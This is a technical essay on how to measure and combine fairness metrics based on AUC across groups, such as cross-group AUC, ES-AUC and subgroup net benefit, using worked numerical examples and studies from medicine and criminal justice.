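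### Whether a gap between cross-group AUCs is a fault

The score in the example is calibrated within both groups. If its three levels capture all the information about a person's risk in the available data, no other ranking based on those data has a higher pooled AUC. The gap between 0.883 and 0.600 can therefore result from different base rates and imperfect prediction, as the unequal error rates do, even without a careless developer or a biased model.

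Kallus and Zhou's xAUC measure gives equal weight to random people with a given outcome from each group, however common that outcome is in the group. They acknowledge that when base rates differ, calling an xAUC gap unfair assumes that these people should face similar risks of being misranked. Someone who thinks that people with the same estimated risk should have the same rank won't accept that assumption.

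A developer could narrow the gap by ranking people by percentile within their own group, breaking ties at random. In the example, this changes the cross-group AUCs from 0.883 and 0.600 to 0.719 and 0.778. The within-group AUCs stay at 0.754 on average, but the pooled AUC falls from 0.773 to 0.746. The tool would also lose calibration, because it would give similar ranks to people whose actual risks are far apart. Between the 20th and 50th percentiles, half of the people in A have the outcome, compared with only a fifth of those in B.

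An xAUC gap is a good reason to find out who is being misranked and what happens to them, but it doesn't by itself show that a different score would be better.

### Other ways of grouping the pairs

The decomposition gives four numbers for two groups and a hundred for ten. Several other measures combine the pairs into fewer numbers. Kallus and Zhou's own version is the balanced xAUC, which compares one group's members with everybody who has the opposite outcome. The 590 people in A with the outcome outrank people without it, from either group, 83.0% of the time. For people in B with the outcome, this happens 69.1% of the time. The measure can also be calculated for people without the outcome, who rank below people with it, from either group, 69.1% of the time in A and 83.0% of the time in B.

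In each version, the weighted average of the group values equals the pooled AUC, since 0.59 × 0.830 + 0.41 × 0.691 = 0.773. Comparing the two versions helps show whether a disparity mainly affects people who have the outcome or people who don't. In the example, it affects both equally because the groups are mirror images.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, arrived at similar measures from a different problem. They worked on models that score online comments for toxicity, and such models had learned to associate the names of frequently attacked groups, such as "gay" and "muslim", with abuse. For each group they calculate three AUCs, treating all comments outside the group as "background":

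- Subgroup AUC uses only comments about the group, so it is the within-group AUC.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with harmless comments about the group. A low value means that harmless comments about the group score too high and are likely to become false positives.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic comments about the group. A low value means that toxic comments about the group score too low and are likely to become false negatives.

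With only two groups, BPSN and BNSP are other names for the cross-group AUCs. Group A has a BPSN AUC of 0.600, which points to false positives in A, and group B has a BNSP AUC of 0.600, which points to false negatives in B. The error rates at the 0.8 threshold show this pattern. The names are clumsy, but an evaluator can tell from them which kind of error to expect in which group. With more groups, these metrics also keep the total to three numbers per group.

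All three AUCs can be perfect while scores differ between groups. In one of Borkan and colleagues' simulations, a group's scores are slightly too high, but a single threshold can still separate all positives from all negatives. To measure such differences, they add the average equality gap, which compares people (or comments) with the same outcome. For positives, it is one half minus the chance that a background positive outscores a positive from the group. Group A's value is 0.162, because people in A with the outcome outscore people in B with the outcome about two-thirds of the time. A second version makes the same comparison for people without the outcome.

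If both groups have the same true positive rate at every threshold, the gap is 0. But a gap of 0 guarantees equal rates at only one meaningful threshold. Borkan and colleagues also simulated a group whose scores had the same average as the background's but a wider spread, and none of their measures detected the difference. They recommend looking at the whole set of measures for every group, because different kinds of bias can mask one another in a single number.

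### The area between two ROC curves

ABROCA (absolute between-ROC area) compares the groups' ROC curves directly. *Evaluating AI Group Fairness* (2024) credits it to Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019) and gives the formula:

ABROCA = ∫ |TPR_A − TPR_B| dFPR, with FPR running from 0 to 1

ABROCA takes the difference between the groups' true positive rates at each false positive rate, ignores the sign and adds up the results. Subtracting one group's AUC from the other's adds up the same differences but keeps their signs, so a group's advantage in one part of the curve can cancel its disadvantage in another. The two curves in the example cross three times. B's is higher at very low false positive rates, and A's is higher over most of the range. The AUCs are equal, but ABROCA is 0.047.

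That can matter if the tool will only operate in one part of the curve. If a court set a separate threshold for each group so that both had an FPR of 7%, the tool would flag 39% of the people with the outcome in B and about 19% in A, despite the equal AUCs.

ABROCA still shares the main weakness of within-group AUCs, because it compares the groups at the same false positive rate instead of the same threshold. Adding 1 to every score in group B leaves ABROCA at 0.047. For the matching ROC curves that Hardt and colleagues constructed, it is 0 despite the unequal error rates. ABROCA measures whether the score is equally informative in both groups, so an audit of decisions made at one threshold also needs another measure.

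Ignoring the sign also makes ABROCA hard to interpret in small samples. Chance alone makes two measured curves differ somewhere, and the absolute value prevents these differences from cancelling. In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers and Baker (2024) found inflated values even when the simulated groups had equivalent curves, depending on sample size and how rare the outcome was. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) offers a significance test for this reason. Readers therefore need the sample size to interpret a measured ABROCA of 0.047.

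### One number for each group

In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) wanted a measure that clinicians could read more easily. They argue that clinics usually apply the same threshold to all patients, so an AUC that compares patients only within their own group leaves out comparisons that affect care. But they consider a full table of cross-group AUCs unwieldy, since three racial groups produce nine values.

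The group-level AUC (gAUC) is the share of pairs that the score ranks correctly, among all pairs of a positive and a negative case that include at least one member of the group. It counts pairs within the group and pairs with someone outside it, whether the group member is the positive or the negative case. On PREVENT, the US heart-risk equations, gAUC differed between groups whose within-group AUCs were almost the same.

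In the running example, gAUC is the same for both groups. Group A is involved in 241,900 internal pairs, 348,100 cross-group pairs in the favourable direction and 168,100 in the unfavourable one. The score gets 590,550 points out of a possible 758,100 on these pairs, so group A's gAUC is 0.779. Group B has the same number of internal pairs with the same AUC, and it shares its cross-group pairs with A, so its gAUC is also 0.779.

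| Measure in the running example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Within-group (subgroup) AUC | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| Group-level AUC | 0.779 | 0.779 |
| Balanced xAUC, people with the outcome | 0.830 | 0.691 |
| Balanced xAUC, people without the outcome | 0.691 | 0.830 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.600 | 0.883 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.883 | 0.600 |

This is unavoidable with two groups, because both gAUCs contain all the cross-group pairs. They can therefore differ only through their within-group pairs, which the within-group AUC already covers. With three or more groups, each group has some cross-group pairs that another lacks, so gAUC can reflect real differences between groups. But it still combines pairs in which a group's members tend to rank too high with pairs in which they tend to rank too low, so a group that gains from one kind of error and loses from the other can have an ordinary-looking gAUC.

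The balanced xAUC seems the better compromise when a full table would be too long. It needs two numbers per group instead of one, and it reports the two directions separately.

### Why a pooled AUC need not be an average

Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its value in a population is a weighted average of its values in the population's subgroups. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) illustrates this with measures of a treatment's effect. The risk difference, which is the risk with treatment minus the risk without it, is collapsible. The odds ratio isn't. In the paper's hypothetical population, it is similar in two subgroups but almost twice as large in the whole population.

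Most measures of a decision at one threshold are collapsible, meaning that the pooled value is a weighted average of the group values. At the 0.8 threshold, the pooled FPR is 14.0%, an average of A's 24.4% and B's 6.8% weighted by the number of people without the outcome in each group. The pooled FNR is 44.0%, between 32.2% and 61.0%. PPV is weighted by the number of people flagged, and accuracy and net benefit are weighted by group size. All of these measures are calculated from counts of people, which add up when groups merge.

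AUC is computed over pairs of people, and merging two groups adds pairs with one person from each group. The pooled AUC is a weighted average of the within-group and cross-group AUCs, so it can be higher than all the within-group AUCs, as in the example, or lower than all of them.

A pooled AUC can be much lower than the AUC within each group. Suppose a new score ranks people perfectly within group A and within group B, but puts everyone in B above everyone in A. Both within-group AUCs are 1, but the pooled AUC in the running example is only 0.652, compared with 0.773 for the original score. If the new score puts everyone in A above everyone in B instead, the pooled AUC is 0.832.

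The right figure for choosing between these scores depends on how people will use them. If one hospital treats patients from A and another treats patients from B, each with its own list, the new score ranks each list perfectly and its pooled AUC is irrelevant. If both groups share one list and one threshold, using the new score with B on top would mean treating everyone in B before anyone in A, however healthy or ill they were, and the pooled AUC correctly reflects that flaw.

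The pooled AUC also depends on the sizes of the groups. If the example's population had nine people from A for every one from B, with the same distribution of scores and outcomes within each group, the pooled AUC would be 0.761 instead of 0.773. Two hospitals could report different AUCs for the same tool even if its performance for each group is the same at both. Only 1% of all pairs in this population would be within group B, so a tool could rank members of such a small minority badly among themselves with little effect on the pooled AUC.

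### Comparisons that reverse when the mix changes

The pooled AUC depends on the mix of groups, so the choice between two scores can too. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) ask what an evaluator must check to be sure that one score has a higher pooled AUC than another for every possible mix. They start from Kallus and Zhou's decomposition and from recent work on non-collapsibility, including *Collapsibility of Performance Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* by Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026). They conclude that a higher AUC within every group isn't enough, and neither is a higher pooled AUC on every mix of a smaller number of groups.

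The proof uses groups, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, in which half the people have the outcome. The first score gives each person four times their group number, plus 1 if they have the outcome, so people in group 1 score 4 or 5 and people in group 2 score 8 or 9. This score ranks people perfectly within each group. Between groups, it always ranks the person from the higher-numbered group higher, which is correct exactly half of the time.

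Suppose a score ranks every pair of people within a group correctly, and ranks pairs from different groups correctly half the time. If s is the chance that two random people come from the same group, which is the sum of the squared group shares, the pooled AUC is s + (1 − s)/2, or 1/2 + s/2. With two equal groups, s is 1/2 and the AUC is 0.75. With three equal groups, s is 1/3 and the AUC is 0.667. With many small groups, the AUC approaches 0.5.

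The rival score does not depend on group. Everyone without the outcome scores 0, and someone with the outcome scores 1 with probability c and −1 otherwise, so the AUC is c for any mix of groups. Movahhedrad and colleagues set c at 17/24, or about 0.708.

| Mix of groups | First score | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group | 1.000 | 0.708 |
| Two groups in equal shares | 0.750 | 0.708 |
| Three groups in equal shares | 0.667 | 0.708 |

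Unequal shares raise s, so 0.750 is the first score's lowest AUC on any mix of two groups. The first score therefore has the higher AUC in each group and on every mix of two, but the lower AUC when all three groups are equally common. The same construction works for any number of groups. With a suitable c, the first score has the higher AUC on every mix that leaves out at least one group and the lower AUC on the equal mix of them all.

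Movahhedrad and colleagues also prove that deciding whether one score is at least as good as another on every mix is computationally hard in general (coNP-hard). But the missed reversals get smaller as the checks cover more groups at once. For example, if one score does at least as well as another on every mix of up to 11 groups, it can't be worse by more than 0.1 on any mix.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Movahhedrad and colleagues examined 35 methods for estimating how uncertain a language model is about its answers, using 11,019 saved answers from four question-answering tasks. The tasks serve as the groups, and a good method ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. In the half of the data they kept for confirmation, one method beat the other on all four tasks in 239 of the 595 pairs of methods. In 66 of those 239 pairs, some mix of tasks reversed the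 result.

Only 13 of the 62 reversals found in the first half of the data reappeared in the second half under all three definitions of a correct answer used in the test. Mixing just two tasks was enough to reveal every reversal in the data, so the three-group case in the proof didn't occur. In a second test, on methods for detecting an image classifier's mistakes, 15 of 18 comparisons had the same winner in all four families of image damage, and those 15 winners also won in every mix of the families. Neither test involved groups of people, so we can't infer from the results how often a medical or criminal-justice comparison would reverse.

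Checks inside groups are sufficient if each score has the same overall distribution in every group. In that case, a score that does at least as well as its rival inside every group also does at least as well on every mix. Movahhedrad and colleagues gave the uncertainty methods this property by adjusting their scores separately for each task, and all 66 reversals disappeared. The same adjustment is the percentile ranking that lowered the example risk score's pooled AUC to 0.746 and destroyed its calibration. Movahhedrad and colleagues warn that it can throw away useful information about differences in risk between groups.

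Evaluators who keep the original scores can instead test the range of group mixes in which a tool is likely to be used, such as hospitals where 5% to 40% of patients belong to a given group. Movahhedrad and colleagues insist that the range be justified from outside the data, because choosing a convenient one after seeing the results changes the claim. They also show that firm conclusions can require a lot of data. In their simulations of the three-group example, the first score's true deficit on the equal mix is 0.042. Their most sensitive test confirmed the reversal in none of 500 runs with 2,000 people per group, 32 of 500 with 8,000, and all 500 with 32,000.

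## Rules for combining AUC and group measures in one judgement

An evaluator comparing several models often finds that each is best on a different measure. One has the highest pooled AUC, another has the most equal AUCs across groups, and a third performs best on the group for which the others perform worst. Choosing between them requires a rule, and every rule involves a judgement about how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap between groups and whose accuracy matters most.

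### Reporting the measures separately

The most cautious rule is not to combine the measures. Borkan and colleagues recommended this for toxicity models, and *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to clinical tools before hospitals start using them. Each part of the RISED test has its own limit and confidence interval, and ends in a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result. On 99,492 hospital records of people with diabetes, a model passed easily on stability, meaning its output barely changed when the same facts were coded differently. It failed on group performance, with a gap of 0.262 between group AUCs, and averaging the two results would have hidden this failure.

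Reporting AUC and group measures separately leaves the value judgement to the reader. The reader may be the right person to make it, but two hospitals can choose different models from the same figures without explaining why.

### Single-number indices

A competition needs one number to rank its entrants. In 2019 Jigsaw, the Google unit where Borkan and colleagues worked, ran a public contest to build toxicity models with less unintended bias. According to Jigsaw's slides for Data Council, a data conference, more than 3,000 teams took part. The score combined the pooled AUC with the three AUCs that Borkan and colleagues calculate for each group, one for pairs inside the group (subgroup) and two for pairs that cross its boundary (BPSN and BNSP):

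Score = 0.25 × AUC + 0.25 × M(subgroup AUCs) + 0.25 × M(BPSN AUCs) + 0.25 × M(BNSP AUCs)

M is a power mean. For N groups with values m₁ to m_N, it is

M = ((m₁^p + … + m_N^p) / N)^(1/p), with p = −5

With p = 1, M would be the ordinary average. As p falls, low values count for more, and M approaches the lowest value. In the running example, the two BPSN AUCs are 0.600 and 0.883. Their average is 0.741 but their power mean is 0.671, and a small improvement to the lower one raises M about ten times as much as the same improvement to the higher one. The overall score is 0.717.

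Choosing the power mean's exponent, p, and the four weights requires a value judgement. Three quarters of the score depends on group measures, and a rarely mentioned group counts as much as a frequently mentioned one. *HateXplain* (2020), a benchmark for detecting hate speech, uses the same kind of power mean but reports the three results separately, so it needs no weights.

Small details of the code can also change the result. The grader in mlebench, a set of competitions that OpenAI uses to test AI agents, applies this formula to nine identity groups, but first rounds every prediction to 0 or 1. This turns each AUC into the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate at a threshold of 0.5. A team could therefore change its result by rescaling its predictions without changing their order.

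Medical imaging researchers often use a different index, equity-scaled AUC (ES-AUC). It comes from Luo, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Harvard Glaucoma Fairness*, who define it as

ES-AUC = AUC / (1 + Σ |AUC − AUC_g|)

where AUC_g is the AUC within group g and the sum covers all the groups. They wanted to avoid a weakness of measures that look only at gaps, which give a perfect result to a model that is equally bad for everyone. ES-AUC can't exceed the pooled AUC, and it equals it only if every group has that same AUC. For a model with an AUC of 0.80, gaps that add up to 0.05 lower the index as much as losing about 0.04 of AUC would.

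In the running example, the pooled AUC is 0.773 and both groups have an AUC of 0.754. The gaps between the pooled AUC and each group's AUC add up to 0.038, so ES-AUC is 0.773/1.038, or 0.745. ES-AUC penalizes the score for inequality even though the group AUCs are equal, because cross-group pairs raise the pooled AUC above both. It also doesn't reflect the wide gap in error rates at the 0.8 threshold.

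ES-AUC can also fall when a model improves. Suppose a new model raised the AUC in A from 0.754 to 0.854 and left the AUC in B and both cross-group AUCs unchanged. The pooled AUC would rise to 0.797, but ES-AUC would drop to 0.725, giving a developer who trained for ES-AUC a reason to reject the new model.

A model can have a high ES-AUC and still have very different error rates across groups, as Luo and colleagues' own results show. They tested ten methods of training a glaucoma detector on eye scans from equal numbers of Asian, Black and white patients. The method with the best ES-AUC, 0.810, also had the widest equalized-odds gap, 15.2 percentage points. Another method had a gap of 6.3 points and a slightly higher pooled AUC, but an ES-AUC of only 0.787. Readers can check for such a conflict in *FairEnc* (2026), which reports both measures for its glaucoma models, but not in *People-Centred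 Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), which uses ES-AUC alone to assess fairness.

Papers also use the name ES-AUC for different formulas, so a figure means little without its formula. *Fair Distillation* (2024) averages the gaps instead of adding them, which gives 0.759 in the example. *FairMedFM* (2024) replaces the sum with the standard deviation of the group AUCs, which is zero here, so the result is 0.773. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) prints a minus sign in place of the plus, which would give 0.803. This is probably a misprint, because the index would then rise as the gaps widened.

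A third index, called FATE in *FairREAD* (2024), compares a model with one trained in the ordinary way. It subtracts the relative change in the gap from the relative change in AUC. When the gap is already small, a slight reduction in it can therefore outweigh a large loss of AUC. If a model's AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.50, no better than chance, while its gap shrank from 0.02 to 0.01, the index would be −0.375 + 0.5, or +0.125, which counts as an improvement.

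### Limits, margins and the worst-off group

An evaluator can set a limit on the gap between groups and choose the model with the highest AUC among those that meet it, instead of trading accuracy against equality at a fixed rate. A model just over the limit is then rejected however high its AUC, while one just under it incurs no penalty for its gap. Someone also has to choose the limit. And the rule doesn't distinguish a model that meets the limit by ranking the worse-served group better from one that meets it by ranking the better-served group worse.

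The reverse approach limits the loss of accuracy. Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, accept a change to a model only if it narrows the gap between group AUCs and lowers overall AUC by no more than 0.02. They applied this test to 24 modified classifiers for skin lesions and chest X-rays, some of them based on simulated quantum circuits, and 14 passed. The classifier with the smallest gap, 0.011 between skin-type groups, failed because training it to ignore skin type had lowered its AUC from 0.737 to 0.695.

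The margin is a convention, as Franco and colleagues say, and a hospital would need to set its own. Their margin is also too narrow for their data. Results varied between repeated runs by about 0.03 on the X-rays and 0.05 on the skin images, yet one classifier failed because its AUC fell by 0.021. A margin on overall AUC also doesn't protect each group, since a gain in one group can mask a loss in another. Franco and colleagues would prefer to apply the margin to each group separately, but they calculated group AUCs only for the unmodified classifiers.

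*Minimax AUC Fairness* (2022) proposes training a model to make its lowest AUC as high as possible, counting cross-group as well as within-group AUCs. This rule needs no limit or margin. It follows the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare in them. A gap is a problem only if closing it would raise the lowest AUC. The drawback is that any gain for the worst-off group, however small, outweighs any loss to the others, as long as none of them falls below it.

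An evaluator who doesn't want to decide how much AUC to give up for a smaller gap between groups can discard only those models that another model beats on one measure and at least equals on the other. The remaining models form the Pareto front. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* plots such fronts for several kinds of medical image. For skin images, where the gaps were under 2%, most models offered a good compromise, including those from ordinary training. The evaluator must still choose among the models on the front, and which models are on it depends on the measures used.

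### Net benefit

All of these rules treat accuracy or equality as the goal. Net benefit measures the value of the decisions instead. With t as the threshold probability, it is

Net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of people

At t = 0.6 in the running example, a false alarm cancels out one and a half correct flags, and the tool should flag only the people at 0.8. This gives (400 − 1.5 × 100)/1,000 = 0.25 in group A and (160 − 1.5 × 40)/1,000 = 0.10 in group B.

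Each flag is worth the same in both groups, 0.8 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5, because the PPV is 80% in each. But the tool flags half of the people in A and only a fifth of those in B, because fewer people in B are at high risk. Its net benefit is therefore 0.25 in A and 0.10 in B. Even a perfect tool could reach only 0.41 in B, compared with 0.59 in A, since net benefit can't exceed the base rate. If B had A's base rate but kept its own error rates, its net benefit would be 0.19. The remaining 0.06 of the gap comes from the difference in error rates.

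Comparing net benefit between groups is therefore misleading. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, point out that a policy of treating nobody scores zero in every group, although it leaves more sick people untreated where the disease is more common. The usual formula drops a term for the base rate, which makes no difference when comparing models on the same people but does when comparing groups. They put it back:

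Subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + λ × net benefit

A healthy, untreated person counts as 1 and a sick, untreated person as 0. The treatment's effectiveness, λ, ranges from 0 (useless) to 1 (a complete cure). Without the tool, group A in the example would be at 0.41 and group B at 0.59. With the tool and λ = 1, A rises by 0.25 to 0.66 and B by 0.10 to 0.69. A is still slightly worse off, but the difference in health narrows from 0.18 to 0.03, even though the tool's error rates are very unequal.

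The equalized-odds rule for the same scores equalizes error rates but lowers net benefit in both groups, from 0.25 to 0.24 in A and from 0.10 to 0.03 in B. It flags some people with a score of 0.5, who aren't worth flagging when t is 0.6.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the measure on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a health database, using a model to decide who should be offered a diabetes prevention programme. They set t at 15% and λ at 0.58. With nobody in the programme, subgroup net benefit was 0.9801 for white people and 0.9380 for Asian people. A model that included ethnicity raised these figures to 0.9808 and 0.9435. Offering the programme to a random 5% of people narrowed the gap about half as much, but did so by making both groups worse off.

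Subgroup net benefit is an average over people, so with unlimited resources the evaluator can use whichever model works best in each group, and maximizing the total doesn't conflict with helping the worst-off group. With limited resources, the two can conflict. When Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues allowed lung cancer scans for only 3% of people, they had to choose between the highest overall benefit and the highest benefit for the most deprived fifth. The choice changed overall net benefit by at most 0.8 per 10,000 people, but it changed net benefit for the most deprived fifth by 4.2. Giving priority to that group therefore reduced the overall benefit only slightly in this case, though a health service can't use the formula to decide whether it should do so.

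Net benefit also adds gains and losses together regardless of who receives them. That is reasonable when a flag leads to treatment that helps the patient. But when a flag leads to detention, most of the gain goes to other people and the harm falls on the person flagged, so a high net benefit in a group doesn't mean the tool is good for the group's members.

### Three models, three winners

Suppose an evaluator has three models for the 2,000 people in the running example. P is the original score. Q came from ordinary training on new data, and R from an attempt to improve on Q for group B. Q and R also have three score levels, with these numbers of people with and without the outcome:

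| Level | Q, group A | Q, group B | R, group A | R, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 500 / 50 | 150 / 50 | 440 / 80 | 190 / 50 |
| Middle | 65 / 100 | 150 / 150 | 115 / 120 | 130 / 130 |
| Bottom | 25 / 260 | 110 / 390 | 35 / 210 | 90 / 410 |

At t = 0.6, all three models should flag only their top level. The measures come out as follows, with the best value in each row in bold:

| Measure | P | Q | R |
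|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUC | 0.773 | **0.828** | 0.810 |
| AUC in A / in B | 0.754 / 0.754 | 0.893 / 0.727 | 0.817 / 0.775 |
| Gap between group AUCs | **0** | 0.165 | 0.041 |
| Lowest within-group AUC | 0.754 | 0.727 | **0.775** |
| Lowest AUC, cross-group included | 0.600 | **0.705** | 0.683 |
| Jigsaw score | 0.717 | **0.789** | 0.776 |
| ES-AUC | 0.745 | 0.711 | **0.778** |
| FATE, compared with Q | **0.934** | 0 | 0.729 |
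| Net benefit, both groups together | 0.175 | **0.250** | 0.218 |
| Lower subgroup net benefit (λ = 1) | 0.660 | 0.665 | **0.705** |

Each of the three indices ranks a different classifier first. The Jigsaw score puts Q first and ES-AUC puts it last, because Q ranks cross-group pairs well but has very unequal group AUCs. The worst-group rule selects R if it covers only within-group pairs, and Q if it also covers cross-group pairs.

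If the gap between group AUCs may be at most 0.02, only P qualifies, although R ranks people more accurately in both groups. If a model's pooled AUC may be at most 0.02 below Q's, R is the only alternative to Q that qualifies. All three models are on the Pareto front for pooled AUC and gap, but P is not on the front for AUC in A and AUC in B. An evaluator who required calibration within groups would choose P, since Q's top level corresponds to a 91% risk in A and a 75% risk in B.

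Anyone who picks the rule after seeing this table can justify any of the models, so the evaluator should settle the rule and the reasons for it beforehand. The evaluator should also consider options beyond choosing one of these three models. Using Q for group A and R for group B would give a net benefit of 0.270 for the two groups together, more than any single model, and would match R's result for the worse-off group. But the tool would then have to use group membership, and some researchers object to using ethnicity this way in medicine.

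### Equal performance or a minimum for everyone

These rules reflect a disagreement about whether groups should get equal performance or whether every group should get performance that is good enough. The main argument against requiring equality is that it can cause levelling down, in which a model ranks patients in group A less accurately without helping patients in group B. This happened when the limit on gaps led to choosing P over R. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues consider strict equality the wrong aim for clinical models for this reason, though they allow that it may suit other fields.

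The case for equality between groups is stronger where people compete for the same places or where being flagged is a punishment. If one group's members are wrongly jailed 3.6 times as often as another's, they have a complaint even if their own group's rate is under an agreed maximum. A minimum also allows a gap of any size between groups that meet it. For example, Q would pass a minimum AUC of 0.70 in every group, although its AUC is 0.165 higher in A than in B.

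A minimum also needs a basis, and net benefit offers a more natural one than AUC. In every group, the tool should have a higher net benefit than either flagging nobody or flagging everybody. In the example, flagging nobody has a net benefit of 0, while flagging everybody has −0.025 in A and −0.475 in B. P, Q and R all pass, so this minimum screens out harmful tools but doesn't help to choose between useful ones.

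For treatments that benefit the patient, it seems better to set a minimum standard for every group, then give priority to the worst-off and investigate the cause of any remaining gap. For detention and other penalties, gaps in error rates need a separate limit. Barr and colleagues conclude that no single fairness measure suits every context, so developers should state openly which aim they have chosen.

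Without a minimum AUC for each group, a classifier can pass a test and still serve one group poorly, as Franco and colleagues' X-ray results show. One ordinary classifier had an AUC of 0.531 for patients aged 40 or under, barely better than chance, and 0.840 for those aged 41 to 60. Training it to disregard age narrowed the gap by 0.090 without lowering its overall AUC, so the modified classifier passed their test. The gap was still about 0.22, and they judged that none of their modified classifiers served the youngest patients well enough for responsible use.

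## Why measured gaps between groups can mislead

Every rule for combining the measures starts from a measured gap between groups, such as the lower AUC for younger patients in Franco and colleagues' X-ray tests. A flaw in the classifier could cause this gap, but it could also appear if disease were harder to see on younger patients' X-rays, if doctors had recorded these patients' diagnoses less reliably, or if the test included very few young patients who were ill.

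### Groups with different risks

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) consider the best possible model, which gives everybody their true probability of the outcome given the available data. They show that even this model usually performs differently in different groups, however large and representative the data are. The differences to expect in performance depend on why the groups differ, which they describe with causal graphs (diagrams with arrows from causes to effects).

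In some problems the model's inputs cause the outcome, as when smoking leads to heart disease. Groups can then differ in how common the causes are (covariate shift) or in how much risk the same causes bring (outcome shift). In other problems the outcome causes the inputs, as when a disease produces symptoms. Groups can then differ in how common the disease is (label shift) or in the symptoms it produces (presentation shift). The table lists what the best possible model guarantees in each case.

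| Difference between groups | Calibration within groups | Equal error rates at every threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | No |
| Outcome shift | Only if the model uses group membership | No |
| Label shift | Only if the model uses group membership | Only if the model ignores group membership |
| Presentation shift | Only if the model uses group membership | No |
| Mixtures of these | Only if the model uses group membership | No |

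Label shift is the only case in which equal error rates follow from the causal structure. In Pfohl and colleagues' simulation of it, half of one group and a tenth of the other have the outcome. In both groups, a single measurement follows a bell curve centred on 1 for people with the outcome and on −1 for people without it. If the groups are the same size and the threshold is 50% risk, the best model that ignores group membership flags everyone whose measurement is above 0.42. Its TPR is 71.8% and its FPR is 7.7% in both groups.

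A model that uses group membership can do better, because a borderline measurement is more likely to indicate disease in a group where disease is common. It flags measurements above 0 in the first group and above 1.10 in the second. The share of wrong decisions falls from 13.9% to 11.4% overall, and it falls in both groups. But the TPR is now 84.1% in the first group and 46.1% in the second, and the FPR is 15.9% in the first and 1.8% in the second. Someone judging by equalized odds would pick the model that makes more mistakes in each group.

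Pfohl and colleagues suggest checking whether a known difference between groups accounts for a gap. The evaluator picks a control variable, such as age or the score itself, and weights each person in the whole population in proportion to the chance that someone with their value of that variable belongs to the group. This gives the weighted population the same mix of ages or scores as the group. If the tool's FPR in the weighted population matches the group's FPR, the mix explains why the group's FPR differs from everyone else's.

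In the running example, the FPR at the 0.8 threshold is 14.0% overall and 24.4% in group A. If we weight the 2,000 people to match group A's distribution of scores (20% at 0.2, 30% at 0.5 and 50% at 0.8), 41 of every 100 weighted people do not have the outcome, and 10 of those 41 score 0.8. The weighted FPR is therefore also 24.4%, so the distribution of scores explains the whole difference. The two rates will match for any score that is calibrated within groups, so weighting by the score tests calibration.

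Weighting can hide a model's faults. Suppose a tool predicts poorly for people over 80 because the training data included few of them, and one group has more people over 80 than another, so the tool performs worse for that group. Weighting by age makes this gap disappear, even though better data would have reduced it. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend using weighted results alongside unweighted ones.

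Simulations tested the theory for each kind of difference, with 50,000 simulated people for training and 20,000 for testing. Controlling for the model's input data removed the gaps only under covariate shift or when the groups' data barely overlapped. Controlling for the outcome removed them only under label shift, and only for models that ignored group membership. AUC, net benefit and the error rates all followed this pattern.

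They then used California census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance, and compared the results across racial and ethnic groups. Differences in the input data explained the gaps in income prediction better than those in insurance prediction. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people with the same characteristics had different chances of coverage depending on their group. Nobody knows the true causal graph for these data, so the experiment can rule out explanations but can't confirm one.

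### Averages that include people far from the threshold

Researchers met a similar problem in human decisions before anyone raised it for algorithms. Outcome tests for discrimination compare how often decisions about each group turn out to be right. If police find contraband less often when they search one group, the usual conclusion is that they search its members on weaker evidence.

In the running example, flagging everyone who scores 0.5 or above is right 68.8% of the time in A and 62.0% in B. The threshold is 0.5 for both groups, but an outcome test would wrongly indicate a lower threshold for B because A has more people far above it. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) attributes this problem to averaging over everyone past the threshold, when discrimination concerns the people at the margin. The paper develops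 a test that estimates each group's threshold and risk distribution together. Its analysis of 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina found that ordinary outcome tests can also mislead in practice.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) applies the argument to error rates. A group's FPR depends heavily on how many low-risk people it contains. Suppose police begin arresting 500 more people from group A for minor offences, and all of them score 0.2. A's FPR at the 0.8 threshold falls from 24.4% to 12.3%, because the same 100 false positives are now divided by 810 actual negatives instead of 410. The new policy probably hurts A, and it changes nothing for the 100 people wrongly flagged.

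The paper also estimates the risk of violent reoffending for defendants in Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. The estimates ranked Black defendants slightly more accurately, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.75. At a shared threshold of 25%, however, Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate than white defendants. Equalizing the rates would take thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these the other way round, which contradicts its remark that white defendants would face too strict a threshold.) A court using these thresholds would detain some white defendants with a lower risk than some Black defendants it released.

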